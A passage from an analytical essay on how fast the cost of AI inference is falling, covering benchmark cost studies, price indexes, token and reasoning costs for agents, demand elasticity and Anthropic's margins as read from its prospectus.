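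The most recent broad estimate is 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise a longer Epoch AI report, Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*. It tracks the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill over about three years. On average the cost fell 47% a quarter:

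*1 ÷ (1 − 0.47)⁴ ≈ 13*

The cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on game puzzles. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), though, the cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

### Why one example fell 725-fold

Roodman and Bye also give an example that seems to contradict their average. At the end of January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at a cost of 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents. These rounded prices imply a 750-fold fall, and Roodman and Bye put it at 725-fold. At 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months:

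*13^1.5 ≈ 47*

*725^(1 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 81*

The example therefore fell by about 81-fold a year, six times the average rate.

Part of the difference comes from how new the threshold is. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a level of ability can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The 13-fold average includes both new and old thresholds, while the example covers only the first 18 months of a new one. If the rate slowed steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, the cost would fall about 140-fold in the first 18 months.

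The remaining factor of five depends on the choice of endpoints. The example ends just as a very cheap model appears. If nothing cheaper than Luna came out for another year, the same series would average 14-fold a year, almost exactly the general rate. Roodman and Bye call the first model o3, but OpenAI released o3-mini on that January date and the full o3 in April. Counting the same fall from April would raise the rate to nearly 200-fold a year.

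Short intervals exaggerate annual rates in the same way. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, a 6.7-fold fall. If the models had come out six months apart, the annual rate would be 44-fold, and if three months apart, almost 2,000-fold, but neither rate would be a sensible forecast for the following year.

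A buyer who was satisfied with GPT-6 Astra still gets the 85% saving. Sol's list prices are a quarter of those of GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer flagship. If GPT-6 Astra had the same token prices as its successor, Sol's lower prices explain most of the saving, and the rest must come from Sol using fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them.

### Hardware, algorithms and competition

The price of a given ability can fall because chips become cheaper, models need less computation, or sellers accept lower margins. A lower margin reduces the price but not the cost of running the model.

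Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes by looking at open-weight models. Competition among hosts should already keep the price of such a model close to the cost of serving it, so changes in open-weight prices should mostly reflect technology. Any faster fall among other models should mostly reflect competition. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they divided the rate of price decline for open-weight models by the yearly improvement in hardware, using an estimate that a fixed amount of computing gets 30% cheaper each year. The table applies this reasoning to their results, with the competition row calculated as the rate for all models divided by the rate for open-weight ones.

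**Yearly fall in the cost of a given score, split by cause**

| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All causes multiplied together | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Algorithms account for the largest part of the price drop on both tests. The term here includes better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and training small models to imitate large ones. The share due to competition differs so much between the tests that neither figure reliably shows how far margins fell.

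The algorithms row is whatever remains after the other adjustments, so it includes their errors. The hardware estimate is probably too low for this purpose, because it tracks general computing performance and Li's index suggests that recent chips have improved more at agentic inference than at arithmetic. Some of the gain credited to algorithms may therefore come from hardware. Hosts of open-weight models may also have cut their margins as more of them entered the market, which would make technical progress look faster than it was.

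The choice of models affects the estimate even more. The 3.2-fold figure for GPQA Diamond uses only open-weight models that set a new best combination of score and cost. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the hardware improvement alone should have produced. Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers design many models for other purposes, such as speed, and that a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model should look at the best ones. That is reasonable, but the buyer must then switch models often to get the full saving.

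Before adjusting for hardware, the price of a given level of ability among the best open-weight models fell about 4.6-fold a year, or 78%, on both GPQA Diamond and AIME, with 90% intervals running from about 2-fold to 11-fold. This is the most useful of these numbers for judging whether a price can last, because it is the closest available estimate of how fast the cost of supplying a fixed ability fell.

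### A price index for the whole market

Studies of the cheapest model leave out most of what is on sale. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how fast list prices fell across the whole market after allowing for improvements in ability. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of ability based on 64 benchmarks, using a method that statisticians developed for products such as computers:

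*log(price per token) = α + β × ability + month effect*

Here β measures how much more a more capable model costs, and the month effects show how prices change when ability stays the same. The change in the index equals the change in the average log price minus the value of the improvement in ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average log price rose by 0.07 a year, but the models on sale also became more capable, which was worth 0.58 a year:

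*0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51*

*e^(−0.51) ≈ 0.60*

The price of a given ability therefore fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. An index that followed each model's own price would have shown a fall of 7%. Companies rarely changed a model's price after releasing it, and most of the improvement came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price.

A fall of 1.7-fold a year is much smaller than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold. Averaging over the whole market explains only some of the gap. Zhu also followed the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, as the threshold studies do. The lowest price fell 37% a year (1.6-fold) for models above the January 2025 median and 57% a year (2.3-fold) for those above the 75th percentile.

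Two other differences probably matter more. Zhu's prices are per token, so they miss any saving from models that need fewer tokens. The levels of ability also differ. Many models had already passed the January 2025 median, whereas the steepest falls come soon after a model first reaches a score. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026. The results were compatible with either a rise or a fall in that price. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so they cannot be used to test the 13-fold rate.

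The timing of the decline raises doubts about any steady annual rate. Half of Zhu's decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall at all. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post from August 2026, calculates that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, and that the decline was speeding up. It uses the cost per task of the cheapest models. Both findings could be right if those models began to need fewer tokens while token prices across the market stayed level.

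### When the scores are wrong

All these rates depend on test scores, which can rise without a matching gain in ability. If a small, cheap model's training data includes a test's questions or close copies of them, the model can reach a threshold that it would miss on new questions of the same difficulty. The price of that ability then appears to fall sooner than it did.

Zhu checked for this problem in the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the ability scale, by testing whether models from some years did better or worse on a benchmark than their general ability predicted. Zhu could check nine of the ten this way, and six showed such a pattern. The pattern is consistent with contaminated training data but does not prove it, since models from different years also differ in other ways.

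Removing the six suspect benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. The effect on the price index depended on how Zhu handled errors in the ability scores. With one common correction, the index's annual decline shrank from 53% to 30%. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, it shrank from 40% to 29%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A price index can change this much while the ranking stays the same because the index depends on how much better each model is, and a ranking gives only the order. In Zhu's data, removing the suspect benchmarks roughly halved the price difference associated with a given gain in ability under the common correction. The same improvement in models was then worth much less, so the adjusted price fell more slowly.

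Problems with the price data can be just as serious. The first version of Zhu's paper reported a fall equivalent to 52% a year, using data through August 2026. Zhu took the August prices from live web pages and the earlier prices from archived pages, and the two sources listed different models. Among the 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median change was zero. The change of source caused the apparent fall in August, and Zhu's revised version ends in July.

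Gundlach and colleagues also left out some price increases, which usually happened when a cheap host stopped offering an old model. They reasoned that these increases do not reflect technical change, but a customer who depended on that host would still have had to pay more or switch models.

### From falling prices to falling costs

In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr objected that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so falling prices may partly reflect subsidies. The objection is sound in principle. Suppose a company charges $10 for tokens that cost it $2 to serve. A year later, a rival forces the price down to $1, while the cost has fallen to 80 cents. The price has fallen 10-fold but the cost only 2.5-fold, and the gross margin has dropped from 80% to 20%. An outsider who saw only the prices would overestimate the fall in cost by a factor of four.

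A company cannot keep cutting its margin in this way for long. In the invented example, it could lower the price by only another 20 cents before selling at a loss. Even a very large change in margin would explain only a small part of the biggest price falls. If OpenAI had earned a 90% gross margin on its January 2025 model and none on GPT-5.6 Luna, that change would account for a 10-fold fall. The remaining 72-fold fall would have to come from lower serving costs or from selling below cost, and selling at half of cost would account for only a factor of two.

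Independent hosts' prices also suggest that much of the decline is real. These hosts have no flagship model of their own to promote, and the earlier comparison of Doubleword's prices with chip costs suggests that a host can cover its chip costs at ordinary speeds. Lower margins are therefore a good explanation for a sudden price cut over a few months, but a poor one for a fall of several hundredfold.

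Prices can also fall more slowly than costs, because a company with no close rival may keep most of a saving as profit. The fall in the price of a single company's model can therefore be larger or smaller than the fall in its cost.

List prices add further uncertainty, because large customers often negotiate discounts that outsiders cannot see. The prices customers actually paid fell faster than Zhu's index if those discounts grew between 2025 and 2026, and more slowly if they shrank.

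### Last year's ability and this year's model

The price of a fixed level of ability matters most to a buyer whose needs stay the same. A firm that sorts customer emails can move to a cheaper model as soon as one does the job well enough. A programmer who always wants the best model available benefits much less.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost for that second kind of buyer by following the highest-scoring model on each test. Running it became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. The price of a fixed score can still fall while this happens. In their example, the price of inference falls 10-fold, but raising the score by one percentage point takes 100 times as much inference, so the best available result costs ten times as much as before.

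They also estimated how much of the progress in scores would remain if buyers did not spend more. Scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when the cost of the test was held constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, improved those skills without directly raising the cost of each answer.

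A subscription company has to choose between these two paths. Suppose serving a subscriber costs $15 a month. If the company offered the same ability a year later and its cost fell 4.6-fold, the same use would cost $3.26. If it instead moved the subscriber to the newest model, and that model cost three times as much per question (the low end of the range for top models), the same number of questions would cost $45. At a price of $20 a month, the company would earn about $17 a month in the first case and lose $25 in the second, before counting the added cost of any longer tasks.

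## Counting the tokens a task uses

A customer's bill is the number of tasks multiplied by the tokens each task uses and the average price of a token. The bill can therefore rise even when the average price falls. At list prices, a short question to Claude Opus 5.5, with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, costs 2.4 cents, or $12 per million tokens. A programming job that takes 2 million tokens costs $2.33, as worked out below. The average price is 90% lower, at $1.16 per million, because the model rereads most of the text from the cache, but the bill is 97 times as high.

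If prices fell by a factor of 4.6 each year, the rate estimated for the best open-weight models, the programming job would cost as much in about three years as the question does today.

### Reasoning the customer does not see

According to *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026), customers pay for a model's hidden reasoning at the output-token rate, and they cannot turn that reasoning off in Claude Opus 5.5.

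Two models can need very different amounts of reasoning to reach the same answer. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lottery problem from the AIME mathematics competition, which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved with similar methods and answers of similar length.

**Output needed to solve one AIME problem**

| Model | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens | Dollars per million output tokens | Cost of output |
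|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 461 | 562 | 14 | 1.4 cents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11,749 | 586 | 3 | 3.7 cents |

Gemini's price per output token was about a fifth of GPT-5.2's, but Gemini used 25 times as many reasoning tokens, so its answer cost about two and a half times as much. A customer could not have seen this difference in cost from the two answers alone.

Whether the extra reasoning is worth paying for depends on the task. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compares 151 runs of models on seven benchmarks and finds that reasoning tokens improve accuracy more on problems that need a sequence of inferences than on questions that mostly test recall or on tests where models already score close to the maximum.

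### Effort settings

Many models have an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, that influences how long they reason and can greatly change the bill. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 as a coding agent 2,700 times on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The typical cost of a run rose from 11.7 cents at low effort to 56.1 cents at maximum effort.

That 4.8-fold increase made little difference to the success rate on most of these tasks, because the agent solved four of the five at least 98% of the time at every setting. But when the prompt for one task contained only the output of a failed software test, the agent solved it 47% of the time at low effort and 99% of the time at the higher settings.

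The name of a setting doesn't reliably indicate its cost. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports that one model used an average of 716 reasoning tokens per call at medium effort and 417 at high. A thousand calls cost $2.81 at medium and $1.91 at high. These averages come from only 20 conversations, so a few long ones could have reversed the order.

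Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, tested the effort setting more carefully by giving Anthropic's Sonnet 5 the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, five times each with effort set to high and five times with it left blank. According to Anthropic's documentation, a blank setting means high, so the two should have cost the same. But the explicit setting cost 8.0 cents per call and the blank one 7.0 cents, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.2 to 2.0 cents. The model answered correctly in 139 of 150 attempts with the explicit setting and 137 of 150 with the blank one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

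The median call cost almost the same in both cases, 4.2 and 4.1 cents. Most of the gap came from the expensive calls. The 95th percentile was 32 cents with the explicit setting and 24 cents without it. Both versions were nominally at high effort, so the experiment shows that an apparently redundant setting can change the cost, but it doesn't measure the benefit of higher effort. Moon's only direct comparison of low and high effort covers five problems, too few to support a conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini solved four of them either way, at 1.0 cent per call on low and 4.1 cents on high.

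Moon also found that default effort settings differ between companies. If the setting is left blank, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use medium effort and Sonnet 5 uses high effort, so a buyer who compares them at their default settings is comparing different amounts of reasoning.

### Why agents reread their own work

An agent sends the whole record of its work back to the model at each step, for example after opening a file or running a test. If every step adds *k* tokens to the record, then after *n* steps the model has received:

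*k + 2k + 3k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) ÷ 2*

If a task takes 30 steps and each adds 4,000 tokens, the final record is 120,000 tokens long, but the model has received 1.86 million tokens in total. With 60 steps it receives 7.32 million, nearly four times as many for twice the number of steps.

Tools also add tokens to every request. Letting Claude use a web browser adds about 6,600 tokens of instructions, according to Anthropic, before the agent has opened a page. Over 30 steps, that comes to nearly 200,000 tokens. Web search results also stay in the record, so the customer pays for them again with each later step.

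Caching makes this affordable. Smékal found that at low effort, 6.6% of the tokens in these coding sessions were fresh input, 89.9% were cached input and 3.6% were output. The next table applies that split to a session of 2 million tokens at Anthropic's prices for Opus 5.5.

**An agent session of 2 million tokens on Claude Opus 5.5**

| Type of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
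|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 132,000 | $4.00 | $0.53 | $0.53 |
| Cached input | 1,798,000 | $0.20 | $0.36 | $7.19 |
| Output | 72,000 | $20.00 | $1.44 | $1.44 |
| Total | 2,002,000 | | $2.33 | $9.16 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. Without caching, the session would cost almost four times as much. Anthropic charges a twentieth of the input price for cached tokens on this model. At a tenth, the rate on most of its older models, the session would cost $2.69. If the customer pays to store all the fresh input for five minutes, at $5 per million tokens, the total rises from $2.33 to $2.46.

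Output makes up less than 4% of the tokens but 62% of the bill, so shortening the prompt saves little. Finishing in fewer steps saves more because it reduces fresh input, cached input and output. If the session took twice as many steps, fresh input and output would double and cached input would roughly quadruple. The total number of tokens would nearly quadruple, while the cost would rise to about $5.37, or 2.3 times as much.

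The estimate assumes that Opus 5.5 works like Kimi K3, which is uncertain. It also assumes that the cache is always available. If a programmer with a 120,000-token record stops for lunch and the stored text expires, the next step has to process and store the record again. That costs 60 cents instead of the 2.4 cents to read it from the cache, so an interruption can raise the cost of the session by 25%.

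The same task on the same model can cost quite different amounts depending on how the user describes it. Smékal found that giving a bare description of the problem instead of a full specification raised the cost by about 30% on average, with a 90% interval from 5% to 59%. On individual tasks the increase ranged from 13% to 115%.

### When the cheaper model costs more

Buyers often choose between models by list price. Chen and colleagues tested how often this misleads them. In the May 2026 version of their study, they ran eight models on 12 tasks, including mathematics, science questions, programming and work by agents. They compared all 28 pairs of models on each task, and in 32% of the 336 comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use.

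Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more across all the tasks:

*1.38 ÷ 0.20 = 6.9*

Gemini must therefore have used roughly seven times as many tokens, if the mix of input and output was similar.

Much of this comes from reasoning. The first version of the study, from March, covered nine tasks, none involving agents, and 22% of the comparisons were reversed. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills without charging for reasoning tokens, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28. The May version added agents, where the number of steps also mattered. One model could take ten times as many steps as another on the same request.

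The most extreme reversal was on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, where Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 despite a lower list price. Haiku seems to have run without extended reasoning, so the gap partly reflects how the models were used. On the same exam, Gemini still cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, which did reason at length.

Which model costs less to run changes with the task, so no simple correction to the list price would fix the problem. Claude Opus 4.6, with nearly twice the list price of GPT-5.2, cost more to run on AIME ($9.45 versus $6.19) but less on a set of short factual questions ($41 versus $69).

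The 32% also depends on how Chen and colleagues set up the comparison. They defined the list price as the input price plus the output price, which gives both equal weight whatever the task. They ran each model at a single reasoning setting, although a buyer could choose a lower one. They also counted costs whether or not the answers were right, so a model that quickly gave a wrong answer counted as cheap. A buyer who cares about results should divide the total cost by the number of correct answers, as Moon does.

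Others have found the same pattern with different models. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a test of software that picks a model for each request, Qwen-3.5-9B had a lower list price than GPT-5-nano but cost 29% more per query. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions. The extra tokens can cancel much of the savings from their lower prices.

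The bill varies even when the same model gets the same request. Chen and colleagues sent identical queries repeatedly and saw the number of reasoning tokens differ by a factor of up to 9.7. Bai and colleagues, whose work Smékal cites, found that total tokens differed by a factor of up to 30 between identical runs of coding agents. Typical variation was much smaller in Smékal's own tests, where a typical run differed from the average for its setting by a factor of about 1.34. Cost also varies between problems of the same kind. Moon's 30 AIME problems cost a median of 10.5 cents each on Claude Fable 5, but one cost $1.99.

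### Ord and Denain on the cost of harder tasks

If models can do harder work only by generating more tokens, the cost of serving them might keep rising no matter how cheap each token becomes. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), tried to measure how much progress depends on longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 release of Sonnet 3.5, which he took to be its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used, then checked how far the older model fell below that line at the shorter length it used. This gap is the gain from better training when both models use the same number of tokens, and the rest of the improvement comes from reasoning for longer.

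**Where Sonnet 3.7's higher scores came from, in percentage points**

| Benchmark | Better training | Longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the longer reasoning took up to 30 times as many tokens. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it has to pay for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model, so growth in sales does not make those tokens cheaper.

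Ord expects this dependence on longer reasoning to continue, because reinforcement learning needs far more computing to produce the same gains. Using charts that OpenAI published for its early reasoning models, Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that raising a typical score from 20% to 80% takes either 100 times as much computing per answer or 10,000 times as much computing for the reinforcement learning stage of training.

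Jean-Stanislas Denain, replying for Epoch AI in February 2026, agreed that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer output useful, and that new abilities can be expensive at first. But he argued that the expense does not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about 5- to 10-fold a year. In his example, at the 10-fold rate, a job that now takes a $50,000 run would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. Later models can also use fewer tokens, as the earlier comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath showed. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI advertised the same kind of gain for GPT-5.5, which scored higher than GPT-5.4 while using fewer tokens.

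Denain also doubted Ord's 10,000-fold estimate because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, Ord had few data points, and better training methods can make reinforcement learning much more efficient. Denain acknowledged weaknesses in his own rate. Small models trained to imitate large ones do better on benchmarks than on other work, and models below a certain size may not be able to act as capable agents at all.

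At Denain's rates, falling costs offset a 30-fold increase in tokens in between one and a half and just over two years. He is right that the high cost of a particular task is temporary, but Ord is right that high costs persist for a customer who moves on to harder tasks as soon as models can do them. Suppose the hardest useful task always costs $50 when a model first manages it, and the cost of each task then falls fivefold a year. After two years the first task costs $2, but a customer who always wants the newest one still pays $50.

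Such a customer may be getting more for the money, though. According to Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the number of tokens that leading models generated per task grew about 100,000-fold over roughly seven years, or a little over fivefold a year. Over the same period, the length of the software tasks that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from a few seconds of human work to a few hours. The research group METR measures this length, which it calls the time horizon.

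Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that a model's cost should be compared with the cost of a person doing the same work. If a programmer costs $120 an hour and a model does a one-hour job for $6, the model costs 5% as much. If it does an eight-hour job for $48, the bill is eight times as high but the share is still 5%. A rising share would be more worrying, because the model would eventually cost more than the person. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from larger jobs at a similar share, but its graphs illustrating this use made-up data.

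Ord looked for a rising share in METR's results and found moderate evidence of one. He estimated that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. These figures are uncertain and probably too high. Ord noted that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of an older, more expensive one. The chart also shows the maximum a model could spend on any task, and a model can finish many tasks for far less.

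If a task uses eight times as many tokens, a company that charges by the token collects eight times the revenue. On a flat plan, the company pays for the extra tokens itself and collects nothing more until the subscriber reaches a limit.

### Whether cheaper tokens raise total use

When steam engines became more efficient in the 19th century, Britain burned more coal, because people found more uses for the engines. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect, and people now often predict the same for AI. The prediction depends on how strongly use responds to price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand, *ε*:

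*use = A × price^(−ε)*

*spending = use × price = A × price^(1 − ε)*

*A* stands for everything else that affects demand. If *ε* is above 1, a lower price increases total spending. If *ε* is below 1, people use more but spend less. The table shows what would happen if the price fell 10-fold.

**Effect of a 10-fold fall in price**

| Elasticity | Use multiplied by | Spending multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
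| 0.06 | 1.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 3.2 |

The largest public dataset on this question comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. They used the average price customers paid after savings from caching.

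This number probably far understates how much a price cut increases use, because cheap and expensive models differ in quality. In the study's data, Claude Sonnet 4 cost 54 times as much per token as IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro and had nearly 8,000 times as much use. People chose Claude because it could do more, and such cases make use look less sensitive to price than it is. To measure the elasticity, a researcher would have to track one model's use before and after a price change, while its rivals' prices and abilities stayed the same.

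Aubakirova and colleagues also see some evidence of a Jevons effect. Customers used cheap and capable models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 for many more tasks, with longer inputs and more repeated attempts. But the study did not test whether low prices caused this, and growth in total tokens alone cannot show that they did, since new abilities attract use at any price. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which may incline them to see growing demand.

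A firm that sets its budget by the price of a token can go badly wrong whatever the elasticity is. Suppose 500 programmers each run two of the 2-million-token sessions every working day, or 20,000 sessions a month, for $46,600. The firm expects token prices to halve within a year, so it budgets $23,300 a month. Prices do halve, but by then each programmer runs six sessions a day and the agents take twice as many steps:

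*60,000 sessions × $5.37 × 0.5 ≈ $161,000*

The bill is seven times the budget, even though the forecast of token prices was exactly right. Random differences between runs explain little of the gap, because they largely average out over 60,000 sessions. A trial run can help forecast the length of the sessions. Smékal's method for predicting the cost of an unfamiliar task was typically off by 161% without a trial and by 36% after a single run that cost 11 cents. The number of sessions is harder to forecast, because it depends on how much work the programmers decide to give the agents.

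## Reading margins from company accounts

Estimates of serving costs based on chip speeds could be wrong by a factor of ten for Claude or GPT, because outsiders don't know how large those models are. Company accounts avoid this problem because they record what a company paid for computing, regardless of the size of its models. But a company uses chips both to train new models and to serve customers, and its accounts may combine the two costs into one total.

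An outsider can still work out a range. Let *R* be revenue, *C* the company's total spending on compute (chips, power and hosting, owned or rented), and *s* the share of that compute used to serve customers:

*serving margin = 1 − s × C ÷ R*

This margin leaves out staff and all other non-compute costs. It is lowest when *s* is 1, meaning that all the chips were used to serve customers and none to train models. If revenue is greater than the whole compute bill, the margin is positive even in that case, so serving customers must have brought in more than the compute for it cost.

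### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, in a prospectus for selling shares to the public. On November 2 it amended the prospectus to add unaudited results for the third quarter, July to September. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion and compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion:

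*C ÷ R = 9.863 ÷ 16.956 = 0.58*

*serving margin = 1 − 0.58s*

If all the compute served customers, the margin was 42%. If half of it did, the margin was 71%.

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that second-quarter revenue was 2.08 times compute spending. Compute was therefore 48% of revenue, and the margin was at least 52%. Subtracting the second and third quarters from Sacra's nine-month total leaves about $3.39 billion for the first quarter, when revenue was $4.73 billion.

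**Anthropic's margin after serving compute, 2026**

| Share of compute that served customers | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 76% | 71% |
| 75% | 46% | 64% | 56% |
| 100% | 28% | 52% | 42% |

Every figure in the table is positive because revenue exceeded the whole compute bill in each quarter. A year earlier, the same method could not have shown whether serving was profitable. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so serving was profitable only if it used less than 40% of the compute.

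### The 85% gross margin

The prospectus also gives Anthropic's own figure for the cost of serving customers. In the first half of 2026, its cost of revenue was $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.28 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*:

*1 − 2.4 ÷ 16.28 = 85%*

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* uses the same figure. Anthropic spent about $8.95 billion on compute in those six months, so even if the cost of revenue were all compute, only 27% of compute spending went to serving customers. Kahn puts computing for research at $9.7 billion, but that is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in the period. His figure probably covers the whole research budget, including salaries.

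Anthropic's 85% margin for the first half depends on what it counts as a cost of revenue. A company can treat the compute used by free users as a marketing expense, on the grounds that free use attracts paying customers. Anthropic also has to decide how to classify chips that serve customers by day and run experiments at night, and chips that run Claude for its own staff. Counting another 10% of the compute bill as a serving cost would lower the margin by 5.5 percentage points. If the true share of the bill spent on serving were 50% instead of 27%, the margin would be 73%.

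Sales through cloud companies complicate the figure further. Many customers buy Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep part of the payment. Anthropic records the full sale as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The next table shows the effect for a hypothetical $100 sale in which the cloud company keeps $20 and running Claude costs $15.

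**Three ways to account for the same $100 sale**

| Treatment of the cloud company's $20 | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross margin | Left after serving and the cloud company's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing cost | $100 | $15 | 85% | $65 |
| Cost of revenue | $100 | $35 | 65% | $65 |
| Left out of revenue | $80 | $15 | 81% | $65 |

The company earns the same $65 each time, but its gross margin varies by 20 points. Anthropic's real figures vary less because only some of its sales go through cloud companies. A person familiar with its finances said that leaving out the cloud companies' share would reduce revenue by 6% to 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Counting that share as a cost of delivery would lower the first-half margin from 85% to between 75% and 79%, and the minimum for the third quarter from 42% to between 32% and 36%.

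OpenAI records sales through Microsoft's cloud differently. Futurum Group says OpenAI counts only its own share as revenue, about 20 cents of each dollar the customer pays. If Microsoft also pays for the chips that serve those customers, OpenAI has almost no serving cost to deduct from that revenue. Its gross margin would then look higher than Anthropic's on the same kind of sale, even though OpenAI would keep less of the customer's money.

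Before the accounts came out, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%, based on data on its compute. The margin would have been 52% even if every chip had served customers, so PitchBook must have overestimated the compute or included other costs, such as the cloud companies' share.

### Compute from suppliers that own shares

Accounts record the price a company pays for chips, which may be lower than the price another buyer would pay. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing capacity, own shares in it and buy its models. In the spring of 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Amazon about $5 billion. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. A supplier that profits when Anthropic's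 shares rise has a reason to sell it computing capacity cheaply.

Hidden discounts on compute may well make Anthropic's margin look better than it would be at market prices, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. Anthropic paid $9.86 billion for compute in the third quarter. If every chip was in use for customers, that compute would have had to be worth $16.96 billion at market prices for serving only to break even, which means an average discount of 42%. But $5.0 billion of the bill was for short-term compute, which cost Anthropic more than its long-term contracts. If it paid the full market price for that part, the discount on the rest would have had to be 59%. If fewer chips were serving customers, the discount would have had to be larger still.

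Suppliers can also support a company by buying its products. Sacra reports that customers outside the five largest provided 79% of third-quarter revenue, or about $13.4 billion. That is more than the whole compute bill, so the result does not depend on the five largest customers, whether or not they are suppliers.

The suppliers' accounts offer a partial check. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus lists a cloud contract at $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter. The larger deals with Google and Amazon are harder to check because those companies include them in much bigger totals.

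### Why the margin fell in the third quarter

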